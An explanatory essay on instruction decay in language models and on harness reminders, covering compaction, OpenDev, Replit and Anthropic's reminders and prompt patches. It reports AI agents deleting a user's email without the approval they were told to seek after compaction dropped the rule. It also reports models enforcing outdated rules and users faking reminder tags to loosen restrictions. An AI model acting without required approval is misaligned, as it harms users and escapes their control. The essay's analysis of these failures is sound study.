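# Do reminders in prompts hide instruction decay in language models?

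## What instruction decay and reminders are

Instruction decay is a language model's tendency to follow an instruction less reliably as more text accumulates after it, even though the instruction is still in its context. Developers who build products on language models often counter it with reminders, which are pieces of text inserted later in the conversation that restate the instruction or point back to it. People disagree about whether reminders are sound engineering or a way of hiding a weakness in the model.

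A coding session shows the pattern. Suppose a programmer starts by telling an assistant to run the tests after every edit. At turn 2 the assistant changes a file and runs the tests. At turn 20, after a long stretch of opening files and searching through them, it changes another file and announces that the work is done, with no tests run. The programmer types "Remember to run the tests after each edit", and the assistant runs them. This session is invented, but the lapse is familiar. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes it with the same rule in OpenDev, an open-source coding assistant, and observed such lapses consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. (A tool call is a single action by the model, such as opening a file or running a command.)

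The recovery shows that the assistant can interpret and follow the rule when it appears near the end of the text, but not that the original instruction has regained its influence. The reminder is itself an instruction, and the assistant may be following only that one. If so, the lapse will return once enough text follows the reminder too. The recovery also doesn't show whether the original rule was still there at turn 20, since a reminder would work just as well if software had deleted it. A single recovery could also be luck, because an assistant that still runs the tests after 70% of its edits would probably have run them the next time anyway.

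### How a model receives a conversation

A language model stores nothing from a conversation between replies, so software sends it the text so far each time it has to respond. The model continues that text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. The system prompt sits near the start of the text, before the conversation, and contains instructions from the operator, the company or developer running the application. Users often cannot see them.

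A turn is one message from one side, and a round is one message from each. In agent work, where a model acts through tools, a single user request may lead to dozens of tool calls. Researchers therefore measure depth in turns, tool calls or tokens. Depth is how far the conversation has moved on since the instruction. A result for turn 20 of a chat does not apply to an agent's twentieth tool call.

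A model draws on earlier text through attention. For each new token, the model gives every preceding token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to what comes next. The weights add up to one, so any weight given to new text leaves less for old text.

The harness is the software around the model that assembles the prompts and runs the tools. The programmer in the example typed the reminder by hand, but in most agent products the harness inserts it.

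Adherence is the share of responses that obey a given instruction. If an assistant told to run the tests after every edit makes 50 edits and runs the tests after 40 of them, its adherence is 80%. An instruction can require something, such as running tests, or prohibit something, such as deleting a file without asking. Instruction decay is a drop in adherence deeper into a conversation, so a model that breaks a rule as often at turn 2 as at turn 20 shows no decay, even though it doesn't fully follow the rule.

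### Three failures that look alike

Instruction decay happens when an instruction is still present but has lost its influence on the model. A model may also break a rule without instruction decay, because compaction deleted the instruction or a later instruction overrode it. The broken rule looks the same to a user in all three cases.

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives a small example of an instruction losing influence. The user told a model to begin every response with the letter r. The plain model did so at turn 1, failed at turn 4 and was still failing at turn 10, with its own long replies separating the rule from the latest message.

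One way to check whether a model still has access to a rule it has broken is to ask it to state the rule. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing rule, continued the conversation, and scored whether the next answer both did the task and followed the rule. Whenever an answer failed, they copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to state the rule in the copy, so that the question could not act as a reminder in the scored version. The model stated the rule correctly in 70 of 79 failures (88.6%). Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% without it.

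This is good evidence that a model can recall a rule and still not follow it. It is much weaker evidence that distance from the rule causes this, because average success in the main test hardly changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Restating the rule fully repaired only 53% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's failures, though it repaired both of GPT-5.4-mini's.

Compaction, unlike decay, can remove an instruction from the context entirely. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, many harnesses replace the older text with a summary, which may leave the instruction out. The best-known case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, whose AI agent began deleting her email after she had told it to confirm before acting (Fortune, 2026). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes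 Yue's explanation that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "it lost my original instruction".

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated that situation in an experiment. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the loss of the rule may not fully explain them. In one session shown in the paper, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting emails to deleting them, and a restated rule has to counteract that change.

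Long conversations and deleted instructions usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated them for one model, GLM-5.1. The model never broke a company policy that was visible in a conversation of about 5,900 tokens. When a summary left the policy out, the model broke it 60% of the time, and when the policy was put back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. Deletion alone can therefore cause the failure. The test provides little evidence about decay over long conversations, since 5,900 tokens is short for an agent.

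How often compaction drops rules depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues planted rules in long conversations and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries kept around 81% of the constraints users gave in 44 real sessions, but dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, about six times as often as specifications of what to build. The rule about running tests belongs to the group that was dropped more often. Users may also see no sign that anything is missing. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

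A model that stops following an instruction because a later one overrides it may be behaving correctly. Under the rules OpenAI sets for its models, an instruction no longer applies if a later message of equal authority contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. Zhu and Yuan give the example of a user who asks for only Spanish restaurants for the rest of a search and then adds that French ones will do if there are none. If the model finds no Spanish restaurants and suggests a French one, it would be wrong to score that as a failure. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, however, so a user can't validly cancel the system prompt by telling the assistant to ignore it. A model that complies has failed, but in a different way from instruction decay.

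A reminder can make this last situation worse. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models in five scenarios by repeating a rule after the user had changed it, and the models enforced the outdated version in 74.3% of cases. The rate fell to zero when Zhu and Yuan updated the reminder.

Anyone who has the exact text the harness sent to the model can usually tell the three apart by checking whether the text contains the rule and whether anything later in it cancels the rule. The final answer alone is not enough to tell them apart, and neither is the fact that a reminder helped.

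### Early measurements and the attention hypothesis

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured instruction decay, already a common complaint among users, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to be very happy. They then went back to each round, replaced the message the tested chatbot had received with a fixed probe question, such as what it does in London as a tourist, and had it answer again. A short program scored each answer. For the French instruction, it estimated how likely the text was to be French. The probe question was the same in every round, so a falling score could not be due to harder questions.

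On average across 200 conversations with randomly paired system prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, drifted markedly from its instructions within the eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had not been given and could only have picked up from how the partner talked. The experimental design is still useful, but several generations of newer models have since replaced LLaMA2-chat-70B, and the size of its drift is not evidence about current systems, which later measurements cover.

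Li and colleagues suggested attention decay as the cause: as the conversation grows, the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention. The simplest version is arithmetic. If a model spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of 200 tokens would get 20% of the total in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1% in one of 20,000. What they saw was less tidy. In LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of the model that drifted, the share going to the system prompt stayed nearly flat while the chatbot was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Even spreading would have produced a smooth decline. The published plot follows a single attention head, one of the many units in the model that compute such weights, over 12 conversations. Li and colleagues were clear that they had shown only that the two declines occur together, and they offered the causal link as a hypothesis.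 (They also tried a remedy that forces more attention onto the system prompt.)

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, partly tested the cause. The experiment gives a small model two different prompts followed by identical text and measures how much the model's internal states differ as the text continues. The difference shrinks steadily, even though the prompts remain in the model's context. Adding enough weight to the prompt to cancel the dilution stopped the difference from shrinking in versions of the model from early in training, which supports the hypothesis. But Xiang also warns that attention weights alone are a poor guide, because some tokens attract a lot of weight while carrying no information about the prompt. The experiment also measured an internal trace of the prompt, which is not the same as obedience to it.

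Distance may not be the only cause of instruction decay. *Rhea* (2025) suggests that it may also come from early mistakes that spread from turn to turn and from a model's own repetitive output crowding out the user's instructions. If so, instructions could decay very differently in two conversations of equal length.

### Kinds of reminder

Li and colleagues also tested one of the simplest reminders, repeating the whole system prompt before the user's messages, where the user couldn't see it. Repeating the original instruction in full is called re-injection. Current tools offer more choice. Pydantic's *System Reminders* documentation describes an open-source harness component that lets developers decide when a reminder appears, what it contains and how long it stays.

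Reminders can follow a fixed schedule, such as every fifth request to the model, or be triggered by events. OpenDev's harness checks for eight conditions, such as the assistant declaring itself finished while items remain open on its to-do list, and inserts a short message about that particular problem. This keeps a lot of irrelevant text out of the prompt, but someone has to foresee each failure. A fixed schedule requires less foresight, but it sends reminders even when nothing is wrong. Too many reminders also cause problems. Before Bui capped their number, some fired at every step and the assistant got stuck responding to them.

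Bui thinks re-injecting the entire system prompt every few turns wastes tokens on rules the model does not currently need. The shortest alternative is a reminder that points to an instruction without repeating it. Pydantic's reminder, for example, directs the model back to the user's first request. This works only while that request is still in the context, so after compaction the reminder has to point to whatever is in the summary.

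A reminder can also be temporary, appearing in only one request, or stay in the history. According to Pydantic's documentation, a temporary reminder makes a rule recent for a moment but does not keep it in force. If it is added to every fifth request, the other four go out without it. A lasting reminder avoids those gaps, but the copies accumulate. A run of 100 requests with a reminder every tenth request ends with ten copies in the history, unless the developer sets the harness to skip duplicates.

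Tools also differ on whether to send a reminder as a user message or a system message. Bui found that models complied noticeably more often when the reminder was a user message, and OpenDev sends it that way. Pydantic sends it as a system message, which gives it the same authority as the operator's instructions. Under OpenAI's ranking, a reminder sent as a user message has less authority than the system prompt it restates, which could matter if the user has asked for something else.

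### What the dispute is about

Suppose that at turn 20 the coding assistant runs the tests after 98% of its edits when the harness reminds it and after 70% when nothing does. The 98% is its adherence with reminders, the 70% is its adherence without reminders, and the 28-point difference, for the same model at the same depth, is the reminder effect. Finding the lower number requires switching the reminders off and measuring again, which engineers call ablation. A programmer who uses the product as sold mostly cares about the 98%. Somebody who plans to put the same model in a different harness, or to give it a rule for which nobody has written a reminder, needs to know about the 70%. The dispute over reminders starts from this difference and is about whether the deployed system is reliable and whether the model is reliable without help.

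## The case for reminders, as a lasting layer or a temporary repair

Defenders of reminders point out that an operator, such as a company building a coding assistant on another company's model, usually can't retrain the model, but it can write the prompts, choose the tools and decide what the harness inserts. If the assistant has stopped running the tests by turn 20 and one inserted sentence gets it running them again, the operator can ship that fix the same day. A better-trained model might be months away and might have lapses of its own.

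On this view, the model is one unreliable part of a larger system, and the engineer's job is to make the whole system reliable. Bui takes the same approach to problems unrelated to instructions. OpenDev's agent edits a file by reproducing the passage to be replaced, and the copy is often slightly wrong, with a space missing or the indentation changed. When the editing tool required an exact match, these slips caused most of the agent's errors. Bui made the tool try a series of looser matches instead of waiting for a model that copies perfectly. OpenDev also lets users choose models from several providers, so no single provider could have fixed the problem for every user through training.

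Suppose, hypothetically, that the assistant runs the tests after 70% of its edits. If the harness catches every lapse and the assistant obeys nine reminders in ten, adherence rises to 97% (70 plus nine tenths of the missing 30). If the harness catches only half the lapses, adherence reaches 83.5%. The case for reminders is therefore strongest for rules whose violation software can detect. A harness can easily detect that a file changed and no test command followed, but it would be much harder to detect that an assistant has become curt with customers, so the operator can only send reminders about that at intervals.

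A reminder is the wrong tool for rules that software can enforce. For example, a harness could run the tests itself instead of reminding the agent to run them. Bui prefers enforcement where mistakes are dangerous, so an OpenDev agent in planning mode never receives the tools for writing files and can't write one even if it stops following its instructions. When an OpenDev agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments three times, the harness skips the call and inserts a warning. Because the model can ignore that warning, the harness stops and asks the user whether to continue if the agent repeats the call again. Reminders are left for lapses that software can detect but not fix. For instance, a harness can detect that a to-do list has open items, but it can't do the work on them.

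### How OpenDev's reminders work

OpenDev's harness checks its eight conditions after each round of tool calls, before it sends the next request to the model. It checks whether the agent has declared itself finished with to-do items still open, or has kept working after completing them all. It also checks whether a tool call has failed and the agent hasn't retried it, and whether the agent has repeated a call that the user refused. The other four conditions are five or more reads in a row, an approved plan that the agent hasn't started, helper-agent results that the main agent hasn't used, and an empty closing message.

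When the harness finds one of these conditions, it looks up a matching template in a text file and fills in the blanks, such as the number of open items and their names. Failed tool calls have six templates, one for each common kind of error. If an edit failed because the passage didn't match, the message says that the file has changed since the agent last read it and tells the agent to reread it and retry. Bui first used a generic "try again" message and found that the specific ones led to recovery much more often. Because the templates are separate from the program code, anyone can read or change them without editing the code.

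Next the harness checks how often it has already sent this kind of reminder. The limit is two for unfinished items, three for a run of errors, and one for several other kinds. If the limit allows another reminder, the harness adds it as a user message at the end of the text, just before the model's next decision. If the agent still declares itself finished after the second reminder about unfinished items, the harness lets it stop. OpenDev thus avoids trapping the agent in a loop but leaves some failures uncorrected.

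The last step covers failures of the reminder system itself. If a template is missing or the lookup fails, the harness inserts nothing and the agent continues with its system prompt, which still contains the rule, so the operator loses only the reminder's effect. This works because, as Bui puts it, reminders reinforce existing instructions and don't introduce new ones. That describes the rules accurately, but a reminder naming the two unfinished items also gives the model current information about its work. Some of the benefit may come from that information and not from restating the rule, and it might help even a model with no instruction decay.

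OpenDev first used the simplest alternative, a single prompt at the start. In sessions of 30 or more tool calls, its agents reliably finished too early, got stuck in loops while exploring the code, and failed to recover from errors. A longer prompt would not obviously have helped, since Bui also found that irrelevant rules dilute the relevant ones. OpenDev now omits sections that don't apply, such as the rules for the version-control program git when the project doesn't use it. Repeating the entire system prompt every few turns would bring back both the dilution and the cost.

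Bui writes that the system "works measurably better" with reminders, but gives no measurement and acknowledges that the paper lacks systematic quantitative evaluation. The claim that reminders resolved each kind of failure rests on experience during development, without failure rates before and after. This is good evidence that the failures happen and that a practitioner found reminders worth building, but almost no evidence of how large the effect is. Other researchers have tried to measure the effect under controlled conditions.

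Bui's proposed future work is to improve reminders, though Bui doesn't explicitly argue that agents will always need them. Bui wrote the catalogue of 24 reminder templates by hand after watching agents fail, and proposes that machine learning could discover better wordings and better moments to insert them. The paper includes no plan to find out which of the templates a newer model could do without.

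### Replit's decision-time guidance

Replit, a company whose coding agent builds software from a user's description, has already automated part of the choice. *Decision-Time Guidance*, by Li, Kumar and colleagues, presents a system that adds instructions at crucial moments of a long session instead of relying on a fixed set of rules at the start. According to ZenML's summary of Replit's work, *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* (2026), a lightweight classifier assigns labels to the agent's situation. Each label corresponds to a short instruction in a reusable bank, and the harness inserts only those that fit. The classifier can assign several labels at once, so the agent can receive several instructions together.

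Replit turned to well-timed instructions after finding three faults with fixed prompts. Habits from training overrode the written rules, the model followed instructions less well as the context grew, and each additional rule brought a smaller improvement. Only the second of these is instruction decay. The first and third would affect even a model that followed instructions as well on its thousandth turn as on its first. The best reason to expect well-timed instructions to have a lasting role is probably that operators use them against several weaknesses, and fixing one would leave the others.

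OpenDev's handwritten detectors miss problems nobody foresaw, but their behaviour is easy to predict and check. Replit's classifier can respond to situations that are hard to define in code, though it may choose the wrong instruction. ZenML reports that the approach improved Replit's reliability and code quality, but this is Replit's own judgement of its product. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also favours just-in-time guidance, because models start to ignore instructions buried deep in a long prompt. Several teams arrived at similar designs, which makes the underlying problem more credible, though developers who found they needed no reminders would have had less reason to write about it.

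### What a reminder costs

The cost of a reminder depends mostly on where the harness puts it and how long it stays there. The harness resends the conversation with every request, so providers offer prompt caching to avoid reprocessing the same text. The provider stores its work on the beginning of the text and charges less when the next request begins in exactly the same way. Bui puts the saving at about 88% for the cached part. If even one character changes, the provider has to process everything after it again.

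That makes the system prompt a bad place to add a reminder. If 50,000 tokens of conversation follow it, rereading them with the cache intact costs as much as 6,000 tokens at full price. If the harness edits the system prompt to add a 100-token reminder, the next request is charged full price for all 50,000 tokens. Adding the same reminder at the end of the conversation costs 100 tokens.

Copies added at the end still accumulate. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a beta feature to address this. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how a developer can mark a system message as turn-scoped, so that the model receives its text only until the next user message. Tool call results count as user messages, so while an agent is working, a turn-scoped reminder lasts for a single step. After that, the harness still sends the reminder,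 but the model no longer receives it and the developer no longer pays for it.

The harness has to keep resending each expired reminder word for word, even though the model will never receive it, because deleting it would change the earlier conversation. The cache would then fail to match from that point on, and with the newest Claude models the deletion would also invalidate the reasoning the model had produced since. To keep the rule in view throughout a long series of tool calls, the harness has to add a new copy after every result.

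The table below shows the savings for a run of 100 requests. A full-price token is one that the provider processes without using the cache, and a cached token costs 12% as much. The lengths are invented, and the calculation leaves out any charge for storing text in the cache.

| Method | Copies in the last request | Reminder tokens over the run | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a 5,000-token system prompt every tenth request and keep the copies | 10 | 2,300,000 | 320,000 |
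| Add a 100-token reminder to every request and keep the copies | 100 | 505,000 | 69,400 |
| Add a 100-token turn-scoped reminder to every request | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the middle row, the first request contains one copy, the second contains two and the last contains 100, for a total of 5,050. The provider charges full price the first time it processes each of the 100 copies, which comes to 10,000 tokens. It reads the other 4,950 from the cache, and those 495,000 tokens cost the same as 59,400 full-price tokens.

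For comparison, a conversation that grows by 500 tokens with each request would cost the equivalent of about 347,000 full-price tokens over the run without any reminders. Repeating the system prompt would nearly double that bill, while the accumulating short reminders would add 20% and the turn-scoped ones 3%. Cost is therefore a serious objection to repeating the full system prompt, but a weak one to a short reminder that expires. Expiry also addresses part of Bui's concern about noise, because the context never holds more than one copy of the reminder, though a reminder that recurs at every step could still become less effective.

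Turn-scoping works only for system messages, but Bui had more success with user messages. Anthropic recommends the system role because it carries the operator's authority. Bui's comparison predates turn-scoping and came from informal experiments, so developers would have to test whether it still holds for their model.

Anthropic suggests that developers use the feature to prompt the model, after each batch of tool results, to request unrelated files together, or to point out that the user hasn't heard from it for a while. The same documentation recommends a short refresher every several turns when the user has given standing permission for something expensive, such as launching many agents. Anthropic can train its models as it likes, yet its guidance for current models still includes reminders.

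### Why the repair might be temporary

Anthropic has also published the fullest argument against keeping such parts of a harness after they stop being useful. In a 2026 post on harness design for long-running applications, an Anthropic engineer argues that every component of a harness rests on an assumption about something the model can't do on its own. That assumption may be wrong from the start, or it can quickly become outdated as models improve, so developers should keep testing whether each component is still needed.

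The post's clearest example is close to instruction decay. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, which the engineer calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this. The harness had to clear the context entirely and start a fresh agent with a written handover, which added complexity, tokens and delay. The habit had largely gone in the next model the engineer tried, Opus 4.5, so the engineer removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

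Some other parts of the harness became unnecessary, while others remained useful. One agent planned the application, a second built it in short stages called sprints, and a third tested the result. The engineer first cut the harness back drastically, but performance fell and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then tried removing one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed sprints and worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The engineer kept the planner because the builder produced applications with fewer features without it. The engineer also kept the tester, but only for a single check at the end of the run. The tester had become needless overhead on tasks the builder could do reliably alone, but it still found real gaps in harder ones, such as a record button that did nothing in a music program.

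The argument also applies to reminders, although none of the discarded components was one and the evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few long runs. Someone who reminds an agent at turn 20 assumes that the model won't be following the original instruction by then. That assumption is about a particular model and may be false for the next one.

Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) gives similar advice about the instruction files that programmers keep alongside their code for AI agents to read. These files tend to grow because people add a rule after each mistake and seldom remove one. Wendy Breiding, the product manager who wrote the post, recommends reviewing the file whenever a team adopts a much more capable model, and deleting any scaffolding that the new model succeeds without. She also advises teams to try the new model on typical tasks with a small file, and to add an instruction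 only when they have watched the model fail without it.

Breiding would still keep instructions that a model can't infer, though, such as that a folder named "legacy" is still in use or that one particular command checks the generated files. She also keeps hard constraints, such as never writing customer data to the logs. Her post is about files that the agent reads from the start, not later reminders, but her distinction is useful for both. "Run the tests after each edit" may be a local rule that training couldn't teach a model, since other teams work differently. Repeating it at turn 20 is scaffolding. An operator can therefore accept the case for temporary repairs and still expect to always write instructions, because that case only questions the need to repeat them.

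Both groups would insert the same reminder today, but they would treat it differently when a new model arrives. People who see reminders as a permanent layer will carry them over and adjust them, while people who see them as repairs will remove them and check whether anything changes. Reminders tend to stay by default, because an unnecessary one seldom causes a noticeable failure. But it still uses tokens and competes with other instructions, and Zhu and Yuan found that a model will often enforce a repeated rule even after the user has changed it.

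OpenDev's design would make it fairly easy to treat reminders as a temporary repair. Its harness sends a reminder only after detecting a lapse, so a developer could log the first time each detector fires in a session. If the detector for unfinished to-do lists fired in 30% of sessions with the old model and 1% with the new one, its reminder would be mostly unnecessary. Reminders sent on a fixed schedule produce no such record, so the developer has to turn them off to find out whether the model still needs them.

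The engineer's post ends with the belief that as models improve, useful harness designs move to harder problems rather than becoming fewer, which gives the other side some support. If the same holds for instructions, then once a model can follow a rule for 200 turns, people will give it jobs that last 2,000. Operators might then always need some reminders, though seldom the same ones for long. This is a forecast, but it is plausible because people keep giving agents longer tasks. It also removes much of the apparent conflict, since operators could always need a layer of reminders even if each reminder in it is temporary.

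### A patch in the prompt while training catches up

A company that trains its own models may also change the prompt before retraining. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which reports the company's pre-release tests, disclosed that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's reviewers found that it more often suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute, and more often offered a diagnosis that the user hadn't mentioned. The company updated the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chat service, and reported that this had largely resolved the problems. It said it was working on a training fix for future models.

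To test long conversations, Anthropic's specialists write a description of an imaginary user, another Claude model plays that user, and a grader checks whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations, give or take 14 points. On claude.ai the figure was 96%, give or take 6. The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how much the update contributed, because it compares the entire claude.ai prompt with no prompt, and an earlier version of that prompt would presumably have helped too. The model also sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way of coping, and prompting did less to correct this fault. Anthropic left open whether training would address it.

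This prompt patch gave the model guidance it otherwise lacked, rather than reminding it of an instruction that had decayed. The conversations that produced the 58% contained no operator instruction that could have decayed. Anthropic still followed the course that defenders of temporary repairs recommend, correcting the product at once with text and leaving the model itself for later. Unlike most operators, it could retrain the model, but it found the prompt quicker.

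The patch was still in place three months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reported nearly the same pair of results, 60% without a system prompt and 94% on claude.ai. Some of the underlying behaviour had improved, with the model suggesting the disputed substitutes less often. But it still tended to imply that self-harm can bring relief, and Anthropic added more lines to the claude.ai prompt to counter that. Three months is a short time to change how a model is trained, so a fix in training may still come. In the meantime, developers who build on the same model through Anthropic's programming interface start without the repair, because it exists only in the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards of their own.

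## The case that reminders hide a weakness from users and developers

Critics argue that reminders make a product look more dependable than the model inside it. A user who sees the product follow its own rules may trust it with instructions that no reminder will repeat. A developer who liked the product may pay for the model and find that it behaves differently without the reminders. The critics make five arguments, about coverage, unequal protection, silent failure, incentives and visibility, and some have much better support than others.

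Critics also disagree with one another, and some say reminders do harm. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Bernard Fitzgerald calls on Anthropic to remove the reminder it uses in long chats, which he considers dehumanising. Others say reminders do too little, because the model is still weak without one. This view appears more in what companies do than in written criticism. OpenAI comes closest to it, since it has treated the weakening of safeguards in long conversations as a fault to correct in the model itself, alongside other protections.

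In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. This problem is closely related to instruction decay but isn't a clear case of it, since OpenAI was describing behavior learned in training and not a written instruction in the context. A company could try to counter either problem with a reminder, though, and a user in danger would then depend on that reminder.

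### Anthropic's long conversation reminder

Anthropic uses a reminder of this kind on claude.ai. The system prompt of January 18, 2026, in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), lists six reminders and warnings that the company may send the model. One, the long_conversation_reminder, "exists to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations". The wording is nearly the same in the November 9 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), where the reminder "helps Claude keep its instructions over long conversations". Neither prompt includes a measurement of how much it helps.

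Anthropic appends the reminder to the end of the user's message, and the model is supposed to follow it if it is relevant and otherwise respond normally. Because users can fake a reminder, Anthropic also tells the model to be wary of tagged text in a user's message, and promises that genuine reminders will never loosen its restrictions. Anthropic advises outside developers to send reminders as system messages, which makes its own arrangement a little odd.

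The published prompts mention the reminder but don't include its text. Fitzgerald quotes passages that he says users could read in Claude's visible reasoning during long conversations. In these passages, Anthropic tells the model to skip flattery, evaluate the user's ideas critically, and avoid reinforcing the user's beliefs if it notices signs of mania or psychosis.

Fitzgerald reports that these passages turned Claude from a collaborator into a cold critic partway through a conversation. He quotes a user whose long conversations all ended up being about the reminders. Codependent AI, a site by Mary Vale and the AI companion she runs on Claude, describes a night in September 2025 when Claude dropped the companion's persona, treated her attachment to it as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. Vale, too, blames the reminder.

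These accounts show that some users found the change upsetting, but not how common it was or whether the reminder caused it. The January system prompt contains nearly the same instruction about mania and psychosis, and it applies from the first message, so Claude could have acted on it without the reminder. Some people would also say Claude was right to raise a concern with a distressed user in the middle of the night.

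The sudden change of tone might even be evidence of instruction decay. If Anthropic had told Claude at the start not to flatter people, and Claude had slipped into flattery by the time the reminder arrived, the user would experience the correction as a change of personality. The collaborator Fitzgerald misses would then have been partly a product of decay. Alternatively, the reminder may have introduced new rules. The quoted lines about flattery and critical evaluation don't appear in the January prompt for Opus 4.5, although an earlier prompt for another model may have included them. To tell which explanation is right, we would need the system prompt and the reminder from the same date, and Anthropic's prompt pages include only system prompts.

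Anthropic's response to the complaints is hard to find. Codependent AI repeats a report that the company made the reminder much gentler after users petitioned against it in late 2025, but cites no confirmation from Anthropic. The company's post on protecting users' wellbeing describes its system prompt, its training and a banner with crisis resources, and doesn't mention the reminder.

### Instructions that no reminder covers

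A harness can repeat only the instructions someone set it up to repeat. In the coding session, the programmer might say at turn 3 that the assistant must leave the billing folder alone because a colleague is halfway through changing it. None of OpenDev's eight conditions concerns that folder, and the person who wrote them couldn't have known about it. At turn 40 the assistant may still be running the tests after every edit, because the harness keeps prompting it to, but one of those edits may be to a billing file. The text that Fitzgerald quotes has the same limit, because it restates Anthropic's concerns but not the user's requests, which stay far back in the conversation.

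The programmer sees the assistant running the tests and concludes that it is following its instructions, but the reminders reinforce only the instructions they repeat. Researchers have found that models can keep showing visible signs of compliance while violating prohibitions, so it is risky to assume that the assistant is still following the instruction about the billing folder.

A better harness could narrow the gap by having a small model read each user message, save anything that looks like a standing rule, and restate the list every few turns. That would cover the ban on touching the billing folder, at least until the colleague finished and the programmer lifted it. If the small model missed the change, the assistant would probably keep refusing to touch the folder, given how often Zhu and Yuan saw models enforce an outdated rule that someone had repeated. The small model would also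 miss rules that people only hint at.

Defenders can add that the model follows the programmer's rule no less reliably than it would in a harness without reminders. That is mostly true, and it answers the claim that reminders are harmful. The complaint about false confidence still stands, because it depends on how harnesses work and not on anyone's motives.

### Protection that stays in the app

A reminder in a company's own app does nothing for people who reach the same model another way. Anthropic states in *System Prompts* (2026) that updates to the app's system prompts don't apply to the API, the programming interface through which developers use the bare model. According to Codependent AI, the long conversation reminder is also mainly a feature of claude.ai and isn't present in the same form in the API. Vale uses both and so could notice the difference, but she writes as an outsider.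 A developer who tries Claude in the app and then builds a counselling service on the API may be getting the model without the app's system prompt or the reminder.

The companies' own documents contain no comparison of Claude with and without this particular reminder. Anthropic does publish comparisons of system prompts, and they show that text in the app can matter a good deal. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations, compared with using the API without a system prompt.

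A result in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* comes closer to what the critics fear. Anthropic measured how often two successive models acknowledged other points of view. Through the API, the rate fell from 45.7% for Sonnet 5 to 41.4% for Sonnet 5.5. On claude.ai, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness, it rose from 52.9% to 60.2%. Someone who used only the app would have seen an improvement, even though the model had become slightly worse without that prompt. The gap between the two settings grew from about 7 points to about 19. Still, Anthropic published all four numbers, so any developer who looked them up could see the difference.

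The case for leaving things this way is that developers using the API are operators and should choose the rules. Someone building a tool for novelists may not want Claude to evaluate every invented theory critically, and a program that checks invoices doesn't need advice about mania. Most serious products also have their own system prompt, so a test without one overstates what their users lose. But a developer who wants the same protection can't copy it, because the pages where Anthropic publishes claude.ai's system prompts give only the reminder's name and purpose. The developer has to write a substitute and test whether it works.

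### Reminders that fail without warning

When a reminder goes missing, the model usually still produces a fluent answer. If OpenDev's harness can't find a template, for example, the user sees no sign that anything went wrong. A classifier like Replit's could pick the wrong label, and a scheduled reminder could arrive one step after the mistake it was meant to prevent.

In the earlier invented example, the coding assistant skips the tests after 2 in 100 edits while its reminders work, and after 30 in 100 if they stop working. The failure rate rises fifteenfold, but the model hasn't changed, so an evaluator who tests it only without reminders will get the same score as before.

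Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2026, although reminders weren't involved. Fortune (2026) reported in April that many developers and heavy users thought Claude was increasingly failing to follow instructions. Anthropic traced reports of worse responses to three changes that affected its coding assistant Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. One of the changes, made on March 4, lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers. The company had resolved all three by April 20. InfoQ (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" because Anthropic's initial response had implied that nothing was wrong. If a company can take weeks to trace a fault in its own product, its users have little chance of spotting a lost reminder.

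To catch missing reminders, the harness can log every reminder it sends and alert an engineer when the number drops. This is much easier than noticing that a model has begun to neglect a rule. Defenders of reminders can also point out that instruction decay is itself a silent failure. Without reminders, the assistant would keep skipping the tests after 30 of every 100 edits, still with no warning. The argument therefore supports monitoring reminders and measuring how much worse the assistant does when they fail, but it is a poor reason to remove them.

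### Whether a patch delays the cure

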